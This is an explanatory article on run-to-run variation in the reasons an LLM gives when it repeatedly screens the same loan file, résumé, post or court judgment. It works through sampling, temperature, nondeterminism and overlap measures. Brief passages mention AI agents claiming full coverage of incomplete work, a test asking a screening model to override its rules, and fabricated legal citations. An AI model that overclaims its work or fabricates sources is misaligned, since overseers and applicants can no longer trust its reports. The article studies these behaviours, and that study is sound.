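# How much a language model's stated reasons vary when it screens the same case repeatedly

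## Repeated sampling, and why a verdict can hold while the reasons change

A large language model can screen loan applications, résumés or social media posts in bulk, returning a decision and a short explanation for each. The software that runs the model picks words partly by chance, so submitting the same file again usually produces different text, and the explanation can change even when the decision does not. An applicant normally sees only one of the explanations the model could have produced. How much the applicant or an auditor can rely on it depends on how much the others would have differed.

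In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 3,200 a month and pays 1,450 of it to existing creditors. She started her job eight months ago, missed a card payment last spring and has little in savings. A lender submits her file five times to the same model with the same prompt. Each submission is a run. All five runs return the same verdict, reject, and each includes a rationale, the text that justifies the verdict. A factor named in a rationale is a cited reason, and it counts once however it is worded.

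| Run | Verdict | Cited reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | debt payments, short employment |
| 2 | reject | debt payments, missed payment |
| 3 | reject | short employment, debt payments |
| 4 | reject | debt payments |
| 5 | reject | missed payment, low savings |

If the lender had sent out the answer from run 4, the applicant would have read only about her debts, which do not appear in the answer from run 5.

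### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and all the text written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

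Temperature controls how often less probable tokens win that draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula, in which z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The denominator is the same for every token, so p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their scores, divided by T. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by d, the higher-scoring one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

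Suppose that "reject" scores 6 higher than "approve" on the loan file, and that the two most likely openings of the rationale, one about debt and one about employment, differ in score by only 1. Both gaps are invented, but the shares follow from the formula.

| Temperature | Leading verdict wins (gap of 6) | Opening reasons split (gap of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 73 / 27 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 88 / 12 |
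| 0.2 | practically 100% | about 99 / 1 |

At temperature 1, twenty runs of the same model on the same file have a 95% chance of all returning "reject", but only about a 0.2% chance of all giving the same reason first. Sampling alone is enough to explain why the verdict holds while the reasons change.

Lowering the temperature makes the leading branch more likely at each fork, but a rationale contains more than one fork. If there are five forks, each with a gap of 1, only 53% of runs at temperature 0.5 take the leading branch at all five. Later forks also depend on earlier ones. Once the text has opened with the debts, the model scores what comes next based on that opening, so the second reason may differ from the one that would have followed an opening about employment.

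The two-way example is simplified, because a reason has no single token of its own. "Existing debts", "monthly obligations" and "repayments" can all begin a sentence about the same factor, so the probability of citing that factor is the sum of the probabilities of every way of citing it. This matters for reading the studies because a model can vary its wording widely while hardly varying its reasons.

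Real verdicts can have gaps larger than 6. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had the open model Llama 3.3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, the ability implied by short sentences about people. They ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1. The 30 sentences with the word "only", each shown in four layouts of the rating scale, produced 2,400 ratings, all of them 5. When they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of items, the ratings stayed highly stable. The formula explains this stability, since temperature can only spread out probability that the model already gives to other answers. Even at temperature 2, a gap of 6 leaves the leading answer with 95% of the runs. Like a screening verdict, each rating is one choice from a short closed list, though rating sentences is a different task.

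*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a check that is closer to screening. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete pieces of work by AI agents and decided whether each agent had admitted the work was incomplete, failed to mention it, or claimed full coverage. It judged each case eight times on identical input, and all eight judgments agreed in 91.1% of cases. Of the 69 cases that split, 43 were split between failing to mention it and claiming full coverage, two options whose scores one would expect to be close. The formula doesn't guarantee that the scores for a verdict will be far apart. On a borderline loan file, the scores for "reject" and "approve" might differ by 1, and then the verdict would split 73/27.

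Verdicts can hold across runs even when the model writes its reasons first. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) had four models judge whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The answer format put the justification before the yes or no, and verdict agreement across runs still exceeded 99%, so different justifications evidently led to the same answer. This suggests that verdicts don't hold only because models write them first and then look for support. The models judged compliance with instructions, not applicants, so the result comes from a task similar to screening.

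### The basic study and its two measures

In the standard design, researchers submit a case N times in separate sessions, keeping the input, prompt and model fixed so that the runs differ only by chance. They record the verdicts, code the reasons in each rationale and compare the runs. To separate changes in the reasons from changes in the verdict, they must compare only runs that share a verdict, because rationales for approval and rejection will cite different things.

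The step that requires the most judgment is coding, which means deciding whether two stated reasons count as the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, a tax-law expert matched the issues that one model had extracted from the same court judgments in two runs. The expert matched them by content, so a paraphrase did not count as a change. Shergadwala automated this step. His software first reduces each justification to its core, which can be a number, a quoted phrase or a stripped-down assertion. It then converts these fragments into vectors and groups those that lie very close together. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group.

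His threshold for closeness was strict enough to separate "155" from "156". Two runs that both cite a text's length but give different word counts therefore land in different groups, even though they rely on the same factor. His lowest scores, below 30% for word-count checks, show that the cited figures vary, but they don't show whether the factor varies too.

Some researchers compare the texts directly instead of coding them. In a study on documenting simulation models, *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about one research paper to a DeepSeek model eight times and compared the answers in all 28 pairs of runs. Text similarity averaged 0.664 and was 0.199 lower for questions that required a justification. That is consistent with free explanations having many nearly equally likely openings. But the similarity score doesn't show whether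 the reasons changed, because 0.664 can result from the same reasons in new words or from new reasons in a similar style.

Once the reasons have codes, two simple measures are enough for most of the analysis. The first is the mention rate, the share of runs on a case in which the model cites a given reason. In the loan example, the mention rate is 80% for debt payments, 40% each for short employment and the missed payment, and 20% for low savings.

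The Jaccard overlap of two runs is the number of reasons they share divided by the number cited in either. Runs 1 and 2 share one reason, debt payments, out of three cited between them, which gives 0.33. Runs 1 and 3 cite the same two reasons and score 1. Runs 1 and 5 share no reasons and score 0. The average over all ten pairs of the five runs is 0.35.

Comparing runs shows which reasons appear together, which mention rates alone cannot show. Suppose two reasons each have a mention rate of 50%. Both may appear in the same half of the runs, or every run may include exactly one of them.

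Averaging over all pairs is common practice outside screening. *When Stability Fails* (2026) defines run-to-run stability this way for lists of genes that models select from experimental data. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) applied Jaccard overlap to ten long reports that one system wrote from the same prompt. Across the 45 pairs of reports, the median overlap was 0.12 for the entities named and just over 0.01 for the sources cited. These values show how low overlap can fall when a report can draw on the whole web, but they are a poor guide to screening, where a loan file holds perhaps a dozen relevant facts.

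### Four kinds of change

When two rationales for the same verdict differ, the difference can be of four kinds, and the loan file contains an example of each.

| Change | Example | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "debts absorb 45% of income" becomes "obligations too high for her earnings" | 1 |
| Order | run 3 puts short employment ahead of debt payments, run 1 the reverse | 1 |
| Omission | run 4 drops the short employment that run 1 cites | 0.5 |
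| Substitution | run 2 cites the missed payment where run 1 cites short employment | 0.33 |

These changes affect the applicant very differently. New wording or a new order gives her the same facts, though a new order may mislead her if she takes the first reason for the main one. An omission gives her a shorter account that doesn't conflict with the longer one. A substitution can lead her to try to fix a different problem. If the stated reason changes from a probation period at work to a missed payment, for example, she goes from a problem she can wait out to one she can't undo.

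If the coding is sound, Jaccard overlap ignores wording and order. It falls both when a run omits a reason and when it substitutes a different one. The overlap coefficient, which *When Stability Fails* reports alongside Jaccard in other comparisons of gene lists, helps to separate the two cases. It divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller list. For runs 1 and 4 it is 1, because everything in run 4 also appears in run 1. For runs 1 and 2 it is 0.5. A pair with low Jaccard overlap and an overlap coefficient of 1 differs only by omission.

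The prompt affects how the stated reasons can change between runs. If the lender asks for exactly two reasons, a run that drops one must substitute another. If the lender asks for all relevant reasons, a run can drop one without replacing it, and much of the variation will probably be in the length of the list. Two studies of the same model and the same files could therefore report quite different amounts of substitution only because their prompts differed.

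### How many runs

Published studies differ widely in how many times they run each input. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), on fact-checking, used three runs per input and counted a verdict as consistent when all three agreed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a real screening study, scored 572 CVs seven times each. At the upper end, *Thought Branches* (2025) ran each of its résumé prompts 100 times with a yes-or-no question about an interview, then kept the eight prompts on which the answer varied because its method needed variation. A study of reasons under a steady verdict would instead select prompts on which the answer stayed the same.

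The number of runs, N, affects which reasons a researcher is likely to see. If the model mentions a reason in 10% of runs on average, the probability that it appears at least once is 27% in three runs (1 − 0.9³), 52% in seven and 88% in twenty. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 29 runs. With three runs, a researcher will miss most of the rarer reasons, so the model's stated reasons will look more uniform than they are.

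Estimates for common reasons are also rough. If the model cites a reason half of the time, the rate measured over ten runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points over a hundred runs. A change from 40% to 60% between two batches of ten could therefore easily be due to chance.

Some measures also shift systematically with the number of runs, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare. Unanimity becomes less likely as runs are added. If a model returns its most common verdict in 95% of runs, three runs all agree 86% of the time, but twenty runs all agree only 36% of the time. The share of runs in the largest group of reasons can shift in either direction. In Shergadwala's data, this share fell from 33% with 5 runs to 19% with 90 for one word-count check, partly because the largest group always holds at least one run, so the share cannot go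 below 20% with five runs. For a check of valid formatting, it rose from 69% to 88%, possibly because the extra runs supplied intermediate phrasings that linked groups which had looked separate. Extra runs make average Jaccard overlap more precise without pushing it up or down.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the token with the highest score at every step. Identical input should then give identical text, and Cohere's *Temperature* states that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". However, Anthropic warns in the reference pages for its developer library that even at 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

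A model can repeat its answer while its text changes, even at temperature 0. Atil and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. For each question, they checked whether all ten runs chose the same answer and whether all ten texts were identical. When GPT-4o was shown a few worked examples and asked to pick the funniest edit of a band or film name, it chose the same answer all ten times on 95.2% of questions, but it did not produce the same text all ten times on any of the 250 questions. In college mathematics the figures were 50% and 0%, so the answers often varied too. Agreement was lower for longer outputs, which matters here because rationales are longer than verdicts.

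The experiment shows that a hosted model can produce different text on repeated runs even at temperature 0. But a single changed comma breaks a character-for-character match, so the ten rationales could all have given the same reason despite the 0% result. The models are also now old, and the tasks were not screening tasks.

The cause is mostly how providers serve many users at once, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups incoming requests into batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the routines that multiply and add may use a different order for a different batch size. The tokens' scores then shift very slightly. When two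 tokens are almost tied, this shift can change which one scores higher, and the text differs from that point on.

To see how often this happens, the Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the Lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The identical texts are consistent with an earlier result from Atil and colleagues, who got the same output every time when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual optimisations.

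Rounding errors are tiny compared with a gap of 6 or even 1, so temperature 0 would give the same verdict and the same opening reason on the invented loan file in practically every run. The reasons could still diverge later, wherever a rationale of a hundred or more tokens reaches a near-tie. Some near-ties will affect only the phrasing, as at the start of the Feynman texts, while others may affect which reason comes next. Only measurement can show how often each kind occurs in real rationales.

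Many current models do not let users set the temperature. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* reports that the reasoning-enabled models in its hiring tests accept only their default temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found the same for GPT-5, and OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends. Labels can hide this, as in the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), which lists such models under temperature 0 with an asterisk although they ran at their default temperatures.

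## The view that the wording changes and the reasons mostly do not

If repeated runs mostly cite the same reasons in different words, an auditor can treat one rationale as representative of the rest. The best support for this view comes from a content moderation audit, in which rationales barely changed between runs, and an experiment in which most of the apparent change disappeared when models had to pick their reasons from a list.

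### Near-identical rationales in a moderation audit

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined how models judge slurs in 300 social media posts. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them as a term of pride or friendship, and a moderator has to tell this use from abuse. The models returned a verdict (reclaimed or derogatory), a category for the slur's context, and a brief rationale. Five systems could write rationales: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. Each judged every post three times.

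Chance and Chang used BERTScore to compare the rationales each system gave for the same post. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. A paraphrase scores higher than it would on a count of shared words because words like "debts" and "obligations" have similar vectors in a passage about loans.

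All five systems averaged above 0.95, where 1 means identical text. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat scored 1 for all three slurs in the study, and GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation scored slightly lower. A second prompt, which added definitions of the two verdicts, lowered the scores by only 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.013 for Omni-Moderation.

This is a real screening task, and the rationales hardly changed. If the wording varied while the reasons stayed the same, as the view predicts, the scores would be high but below 1. But three of the five systems had perfect scores, so their wording didn't vary either.

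The likely explanation is the temperature, which the paper does not state. If a rationale has 40 tokens and the most likely token has a 95% probability at every step, two sampled runs would produce the same text only about 2% of the time. Near-perfect repetition across hundreds of posts therefore suggests a temperature at or close to 0, or a fixed random seed. Temperature 0 would also fit the difference between the systems, because hosted models such as GPT-4o can vary slightly even at that setting, while the copy of Llama 3 8B that Atil and colleagues ran themselves did not.

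If the temperature was 0, the three runs of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat amount to one run each. A reason could then look settled even where the model gives considerable probability to another, as it does on the invented loan file. Chance and Chang similarly conclude that this kind of stability reflects how decisive the model is, not agreement among independent attempts. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label distorted patterns of thinking in text, avoided temperature 0 for the same reason and used 0.5 and 0.7.

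A platform that runs an open model in this way would get the same rationale each time. That is useful for its records, but it doesn't show that the model has only one set of reasons for the verdict. The slight variation in GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation is more informative, though three runs would miss most of the rarer reasons. Chance and Chang also don't say that they compared only runs with the same verdict. We would also need to know how much a changed reason lowers BERTScore to tell whether the wording or the reasons varied.

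### How far a changed reason lowers BERTScore

Probably not very far. In principle the score can range from −1 to 1, but *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, reports a much narrower range in practice. Its remedy is to compute the average score b for a million random pairs of sentences and rescale:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Two random English sentences score around 0.83 with the language model roberta-large. This figure comes from an example in the documentation of the software, *bert score*, where a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. Solving the formula for b gives about 0.83. On their package page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the developers call the range of scores "exceedingly small" for models of this family. In a forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, the sentences "who are you" and "look at the dogs" apparently scored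 0.86.

If Chance and Chang used the same language model, which is the default for English, their results convert as follows.

| Rationales compared | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, repeated runs | above 0.95 | above 0.70 |
| Different systems, without definitions | 0.915 | 0.50 |
| Different systems, with definitions | 0.911 | 0.47 |
| Random sentences | about 0.83 | 0 |

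Two rationales can have a similarity score above 0.95 even when they give entirely different reasons. For example, suppose two 40-token rationales differ only in the eight tokens that name the reason. If those eight match at 0.85 and the other 32 match at 0.99, the average is 0.96. These values are invented, but rationales for one post do share much of their text, since they discuss the same post and answer the same question.

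The comparison between systems supports the same conclusion. Every pair of systems averaged above 0.9, although their verdicts sometimes differed, and an argument for "reclaimed" can hardly rest on the same reasons as an argument for "derogatory". However, these averages also include posts on which the verdicts matched, so the score for opposite verdicts alone could be lower. Chance and Chang don't report that score.

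Their vocabulary analysis helps explain why opposing rationales can look alike. When the prompt included definitions, the models used words from both definitions whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from that prompt, became the most characteristic term in *derogatory* rationales for one slur and the second most characteristic for the other two. "Positive" also ranked first in several sets of derogatory rationales, because the models were denying any positive intent.

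Evidence from translation suggests that BERTScore handles such reversals poorly. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations in which the researchers had inserted one error that badly distorted the sentiment. The paper attributes the high score to language models giving similar vectors to words and their opposites. The measure does pick up some differences in meaning, since its average on a set of authentic translations fell consistently as the sentiment errors got worse.

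Other similarity measures have their own scales. In the eight-run test in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, answers to factual questions, such as the reference for the paper under study, had an average similarity of 0.921. The content of a reference should be the same every time, so that score probably reflects some changes in format.

Counting what a rationale cites avoids this problem. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, divided into 177 rules. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, they asked the models for a verdict, a short justification and the supporting passages of the policy. They then compared how often two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited each rule.

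| Posts on which the two models | Rank correlation of rule citations | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| gave the same verdict | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| gave different verdicts | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises the more they differ. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it was 0.05 when the verdicts were the same and 0.40 when they were different. A measure based on cited rules can therefore detect changes in the stated reasons.

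The first row gives the view some indirect support. Majumdar and colleagues compared different models at temperature 0, not repeated runs of one model. If two different models rely on much the same rules when they agree, repeated runs of one model would presumably be at least as close. But the comparison used totals over many posts, and two models can cite each rule equally often while citing different rules on every post. Some of the match also follows from the verdict, since a model that labels a post as pornography will tend to cite the rule on pornography.

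### Taking away the choice of words

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, offer stronger evidence because they varied how much freedom the models had in naming their reasons. They used two tasks with synthetic cases. In the first, which is similar to screening, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, a screening task, it scored the risk of a user's prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, drawn from eight categories such as profanity, personal data and requests for illegal advice.

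In both tasks, the model also had to name, in order, the three factors that most influenced its decision. Before their main experiment, the researchers compared 13 ways of asking for these factors. Twelve let the model use its own words, and one made it choose from a list of the 18 field names or the eight risk categories.

To isolate the effect of the list, they compared this prompt with an otherwise identical one that allowed free wording. They resubmitted the same inputs and measured positional instability, the share of the three positions whose entry changed.

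| Task | Free wording | Fixed list | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 | 75% |
| Prompt-risk scoring | 0.858 | 0.240 | 72% |

Free wording inflates the count because the measure compares the text of each entry. If a model writes "investible assets" in one run and "size of portfolio" in the next, the measure records a change. A model that always ranked the same factor first, but chose among ten equally likely names for it, would score 0.9 on that position without ever changing its reason.

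The figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wording would have to vary for this view to hold. In the advisor task, a place kept its entry in 76.5% of comparisons with the fixed list but only 7.1% with free wording. If the underlying reasons were equally stable under both prompts, the model used the same words for the same reason about 9% of the time (0.071 / 0.765), which corresponds to about eleven equally likely names for each reason. In prompt-risk scoring, the figure is 19%, or about five names. Both are plausible for short phrases that a model writes anew each time.

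The assumption of equal stability may not hold, however. A model answering in its own words can cite "wealth" in one run and "retirement savings" in another, and neither phrase matches exactly one field of the profile. A fixed list excludes such reasons and shows the model the same options in every run, so it may make the choice of reasons more consistent as well as their names. This probably explains some of the reduction of roughly three quarters, so rewording alone may account for less.

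Shergadwala's results from auditing AI-written HR texts, a task similar to screening, fit either explanation. The models ran at temperature 0. For checks of whether a text contained a specific phrase, his stability score for the justifications was 97.5% or 99.2%, because the model had little else to quote. For judgments of tone and style, where the model could word its own assertion, the scores ranged from 35% to 83%. His software also compares text, so those lower scores probably include paraphrases.

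### What remains with a fixed list

An instability of 0.235 means that an average of about 0.7 of a place out of three changed on each repeat. These changes can't be paraphrases, since the names were fixed. But positional instability also counts changes of order, and a harmless change can score higher than a serious one.

| Difference between two runs | Places changed | Positional instability | Jaccard overlap |
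|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third reasons swap places | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A new reason replaces the third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The first reason drops out, the others move up and a new one comes third | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New reasons replace all three | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Quite different behaviour can therefore produce the same 0.235. If two reasons swapped places in 35% of repeats and nothing changed in the other 65%, the average Jaccard overlap would be 1. If a new reason replaced an existing one in 70% of repeats, the average would be about 0.65. Any average between these two values is also compatible with the result.

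In prompt-risk scoring, the model has to name three risks each time, which makes it more likely that its reasons stay the same. If a prompt contains three risky passages and the model cites only risks that are present, it names the same three every time and only their order can change. If there are four, it leaves one out, and which one can vary. Much of the 0.240 in this task is probably reordering.

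The advisor task leaves far more room for change. Choosing three of the 18 fields at random would give an instability of 0.94, while putting three risks in random order would give 0.67. Against these baselines, the advisor task's instability of 0.235 is the more impressive result, although it may include more substitution.

Pawar and colleagues report the overlap in cited factors only between models and between settings of one model. In the advisor task, they ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning and at three levels of reasoning effort. The mean overlap between these settings was 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreement on the order of shared factors was 0.936. Differences between settings include variation between runs, so repeats at a single setting should overlap at least as much. If their overlap score is comparable to Jaccard overlap, repeats of GPT-5.4 would score near or above the middle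 of the range from 0.65 to 1.

The researchers queried their models at temperature 0, which suggests that the remaining instability would be larger under ordinary sampling. But some recent models ignore the temperature a user sends or accept only their default, so part of the 0.235 could already come from sampling. The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers repeated each input in this comparison.

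It also doesn't say whether they held the decision fixed. If a model recommended a different advisor on the second query, citing different fields would be reasonable. The instability could then be below 0.235 among repeats with the same recommendation. This matters less when comparing the two prompts, because changed decisions would add to the instability under both. Pawar and colleagues stress that a stable list is not necessarily correct, and they tested separately which factors affected the decisions.

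### Other studies of moderated content

Researchers who repeat moderation decisions often compare only the verdicts. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) had several models judge three times whether claims in hate speech were worth fact-checking, and counted how often the three labels matched. *Hate Personified* (2024) collected 100 outputs per post from Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, at random temperatures between 0 and 2. With the basic prompt, 56% of outputs were hate labels, with a standard deviation of under 2 percentage points. The overall share of hate labels therefore changed little with temperature, but the analysis did not cover reasons.

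Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, acknowledged that temperature might influence a model's responses but assumed that its overall argument would not vary on average. This assumption is close to the view that only the wording changes, but they did not test it by resampling the reasons they studied.

The experiment does show how often a model rates its first list of reasons as complete. Four models classified texts from five datasets as toxic or non-toxic and listed their reasons. The researchers then showed each model the text and its own list and asked whether the verdict needed more reasons. Llama 3.3 70B rated its list sufficient in more than 90% of cases. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 40–60% of cases, yet generated additional reasons at least 80% of the time.

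Some additions may only have repeated earlier points. The Llama models' reasons for calling a text toxic overlapped more in meaning than their reasons for calling it non-toxic, so a longer list does not always contain more separate reasons. Still, Mothilal and colleagues found that the smaller Llama models' additions were fairly distinct from the original reasons. Asking a model for missing reasons also prompts it to find some, and a fresh run includes no such question. The result shows that Llama 3.1 8B could often produce further reasons for the same verdict, but not how often it would cite them without being asked.

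## The view that the reasons themselves change

If a model picks different reasons on each run, an auditor who reads one rationale learns little about which reasons will appear in the next. In the invented loan example, runs 1 and 5 share no reasons, so they differ in more than wording. Changes like this may explain the 0.235 instability that remained when Pawar and colleagues made models choose from a fixed list, though reordering could account for part of it.

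A brief search found no study that submits the same résumé or loan file to a model repeatedly and compares the reasons cited in runs with the same verdict. A few résumé studies come close, but the best measurements come from similar tasks.

### Résumé studies that come close

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open models assess 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, with 20 calls per résumé at temperature 0. They compared decisions and scores, not reasons. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the candidate in every yes-or-no evaluation, whether the résumé met all the requirements, lacked three of them or added three extra qualifications. Its average score was 72 out of 100 for the résumé that met the requirements, 59.5 for the one that lacked three and 81.2 for the one with extra qualifications. Cases like this would suit a study of reasons well,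 because a researcher could compare rationales that all support the same verdict.

A second experiment did look at justifications, after someone had asked the model to override the screening rules. The decision stayed the same in 2,098 comparisons, and only eight of these (0.4%) showed a new problem in the justification, such as a qualification marked as missing although the résumé showed it. This rate counts only errors, so it excludes justifications that changed from one real shortcoming to another. The override request also changes the input, so these comparisons are not repeated runs.

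*Thought Branches* comes closest in method to a study of cited reasons. It grouped the sentences of a model's reasoning about job candidates into clusters, each representing a factor, and estimated how each factor affected the chance of an interview. A study of cited reasons would need much the same coding. On the eight prompts it kept, on average about 46 of the 100 runs per prompt ended in a yes and 54 in a no. Comparing the reasons within each group would show how much they vary when the verdict is the same for these borderline candidates.

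Other résumé studies collect rationales or repeat runs, but they don't compare the reasons across runs. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict, at temperature 0. It repeated runs on a small scale to check its measurements of bias, and reports that the results were stable. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* ran each CV seven times and looked at scores and shortlists.

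### Two runs on the same court judgments

*From Judgments to Issues* provides the clearest evidence that content can change. Its system breaks Italian tax-court judgments into issues, the legal questions that the court decided, and lists the laws and precedents behind each answer. In one case, the issue was whether a new snail farm could deduct the VAT on a tractor before it had started selling anything. The references included EU Court of Justice rulings on spending by businesses that have not started trading.

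The researchers picked 50 judgments at random from about 330,000 and ran DeepSeek V3 on each one twice, using temperature 0 and the same random seed. The tax-law expert matched the issues by content, then matched the legal references within each pair of issues in the same way.

They report agreement as F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the first run's items that also appear in the second, and recall is the share of the second run's items that also appear in the first. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

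F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in run 1 + items in run 2)

The first run produced 78 issues and the second 83, with 63 in common, so F1 is 126 / 161, or 78.3%. Jaccard overlap counts each shared item only once, so it is lower for the same lists, at 63 / 98, or 0.64. Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), and this formula can convert all the comparisons in the study to the scale used for the loan example.

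| Comparison | Judgments | Issues: F1 | Issues: Jaccard | Citations: F1 | Citations: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the model | 50 | 78.3% | 0.64 | 73.2% | 0.58 |
| Two human experts | 20 | 88.1% | 0.79 | 97.1% | 0.94 |
| Model and an expert | 20 | 72.7–83.6% | 0.57–0.72 | 73.8–74.8% | 0.58–0.60 |

On 30 of the 50 judgments, the two runs found the same issues. On the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. The citations are closer to a case of a steady verdict with changing reasons, because the expert compared them only where the runs agreed on the question the court had decided. Even then, the two runs had no reference in common on 7 of the 63 shared issues (11%).

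The two experts differed more mildly. One found 47 issues and the other found 37 of those 47, so they disagreed only by omission. Each run, however, listed issues that the other didn't, with 15 appearing only in the first run and 20 only in the second. These are totals over many judgments, so they don't show how often a run replaced one issue with another in the same judgment.

The gap between the runs and the experts is less certain for issues than for citations. With only 20 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on issues is 79.2% to 97.8%, and its lower end is just above the runs' 78.3%. The instructions also differed, since the model was asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", while the experts listed every issue that met their definition and found about two per judgment. Such a limit, like a lender's request for exactly two reasons, lets a model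 leave out different things each time.

For citations, the experts' interval runs from 94.1% to 100%, so chance alone can't explain the gap, but two features of the design widen it. First, both experts listed references for the same wording of each issue, whereas each run produced its own wording, and a slightly different question can require different references. Second, the comparison used the raw output, before the system's filter removed references the model had made up. In the main validation, 11.7% of the raw citations were fabricated. If the same share of both runs' references were fabricated and none of these matched, removing them would raise F1 from 73% to about 83%, still well below the experts' 97%.

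The last row of the table shows that the two runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with the experts. *From Judgments to Issues* concludes that much of the difference between model and expert is chance variation rather than a fixed difference in what they consider relevant. This matters to anyone who grades a model against an expert from a single run.

### Explanations that read the instructions differently

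A model's understanding of the task can also change. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability between 0 and 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They requested only the number in one prompt, and the number with a reason of three or four sentences in another. Each model answered each prompt ten times per expression at its default temperature.

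Asking for a reason usually made the probability estimates vary less. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model built for fast replies, was an exception when the word was "impossible". In some explanations, it argued for a probability near zero. In others, it chose 50% because the prompt gave no context, and in at least one it reversed the scale and answered 90%, although the prompt stated which end meant the event would not happen. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes ignored the word it was asked about. Asked about "almost certain", it once estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, and answered 1.

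These explanations differ in more than wording. But the number changed along with the explanation, so the study did not hold the verdict fixed. The researchers also found the pattern by reading the answers and did not count how often it occurred. In screening, a run that reverses the scale would usually reverse the verdict too, so any comparison limited to matching verdicts would exclude it.

Some misreadings could persist despite that limit because a verdict is less detailed than a number. Suppose a lender's software rejected every applicant whose estimated risk of default exceeded 40%. If one run guessed 50% because it lacked context and another reached 90% because it reversed the scale, both would reject the applicant, but for incompatible reasons.

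The results for "possible" are more relevant to ordinary screening. Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much more varied numbers for this word when they had to explain themselves. People also disagreed about it, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the models may interpret the word differently from trial to trial, though they did not test this. Screening criteria contain similar words, such as "stable employment", which could mean a long time in the current job or no gaps between jobs. An applicant might fail on either reading. The study makes it plausible that a model would switch between such readings when rejecting the same applicant repeatedly, but it gives no rate that could be applied to résumés or loan files.

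### Low overlap in open-ended research

The lowest overlaps come from *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. Google's research agent wrote ten reports on the same cybersecurity question, and the median Jaccard overlap between reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for sources. The typical pair of reports shared four of 678 combinations of an entity and the page cited for it.

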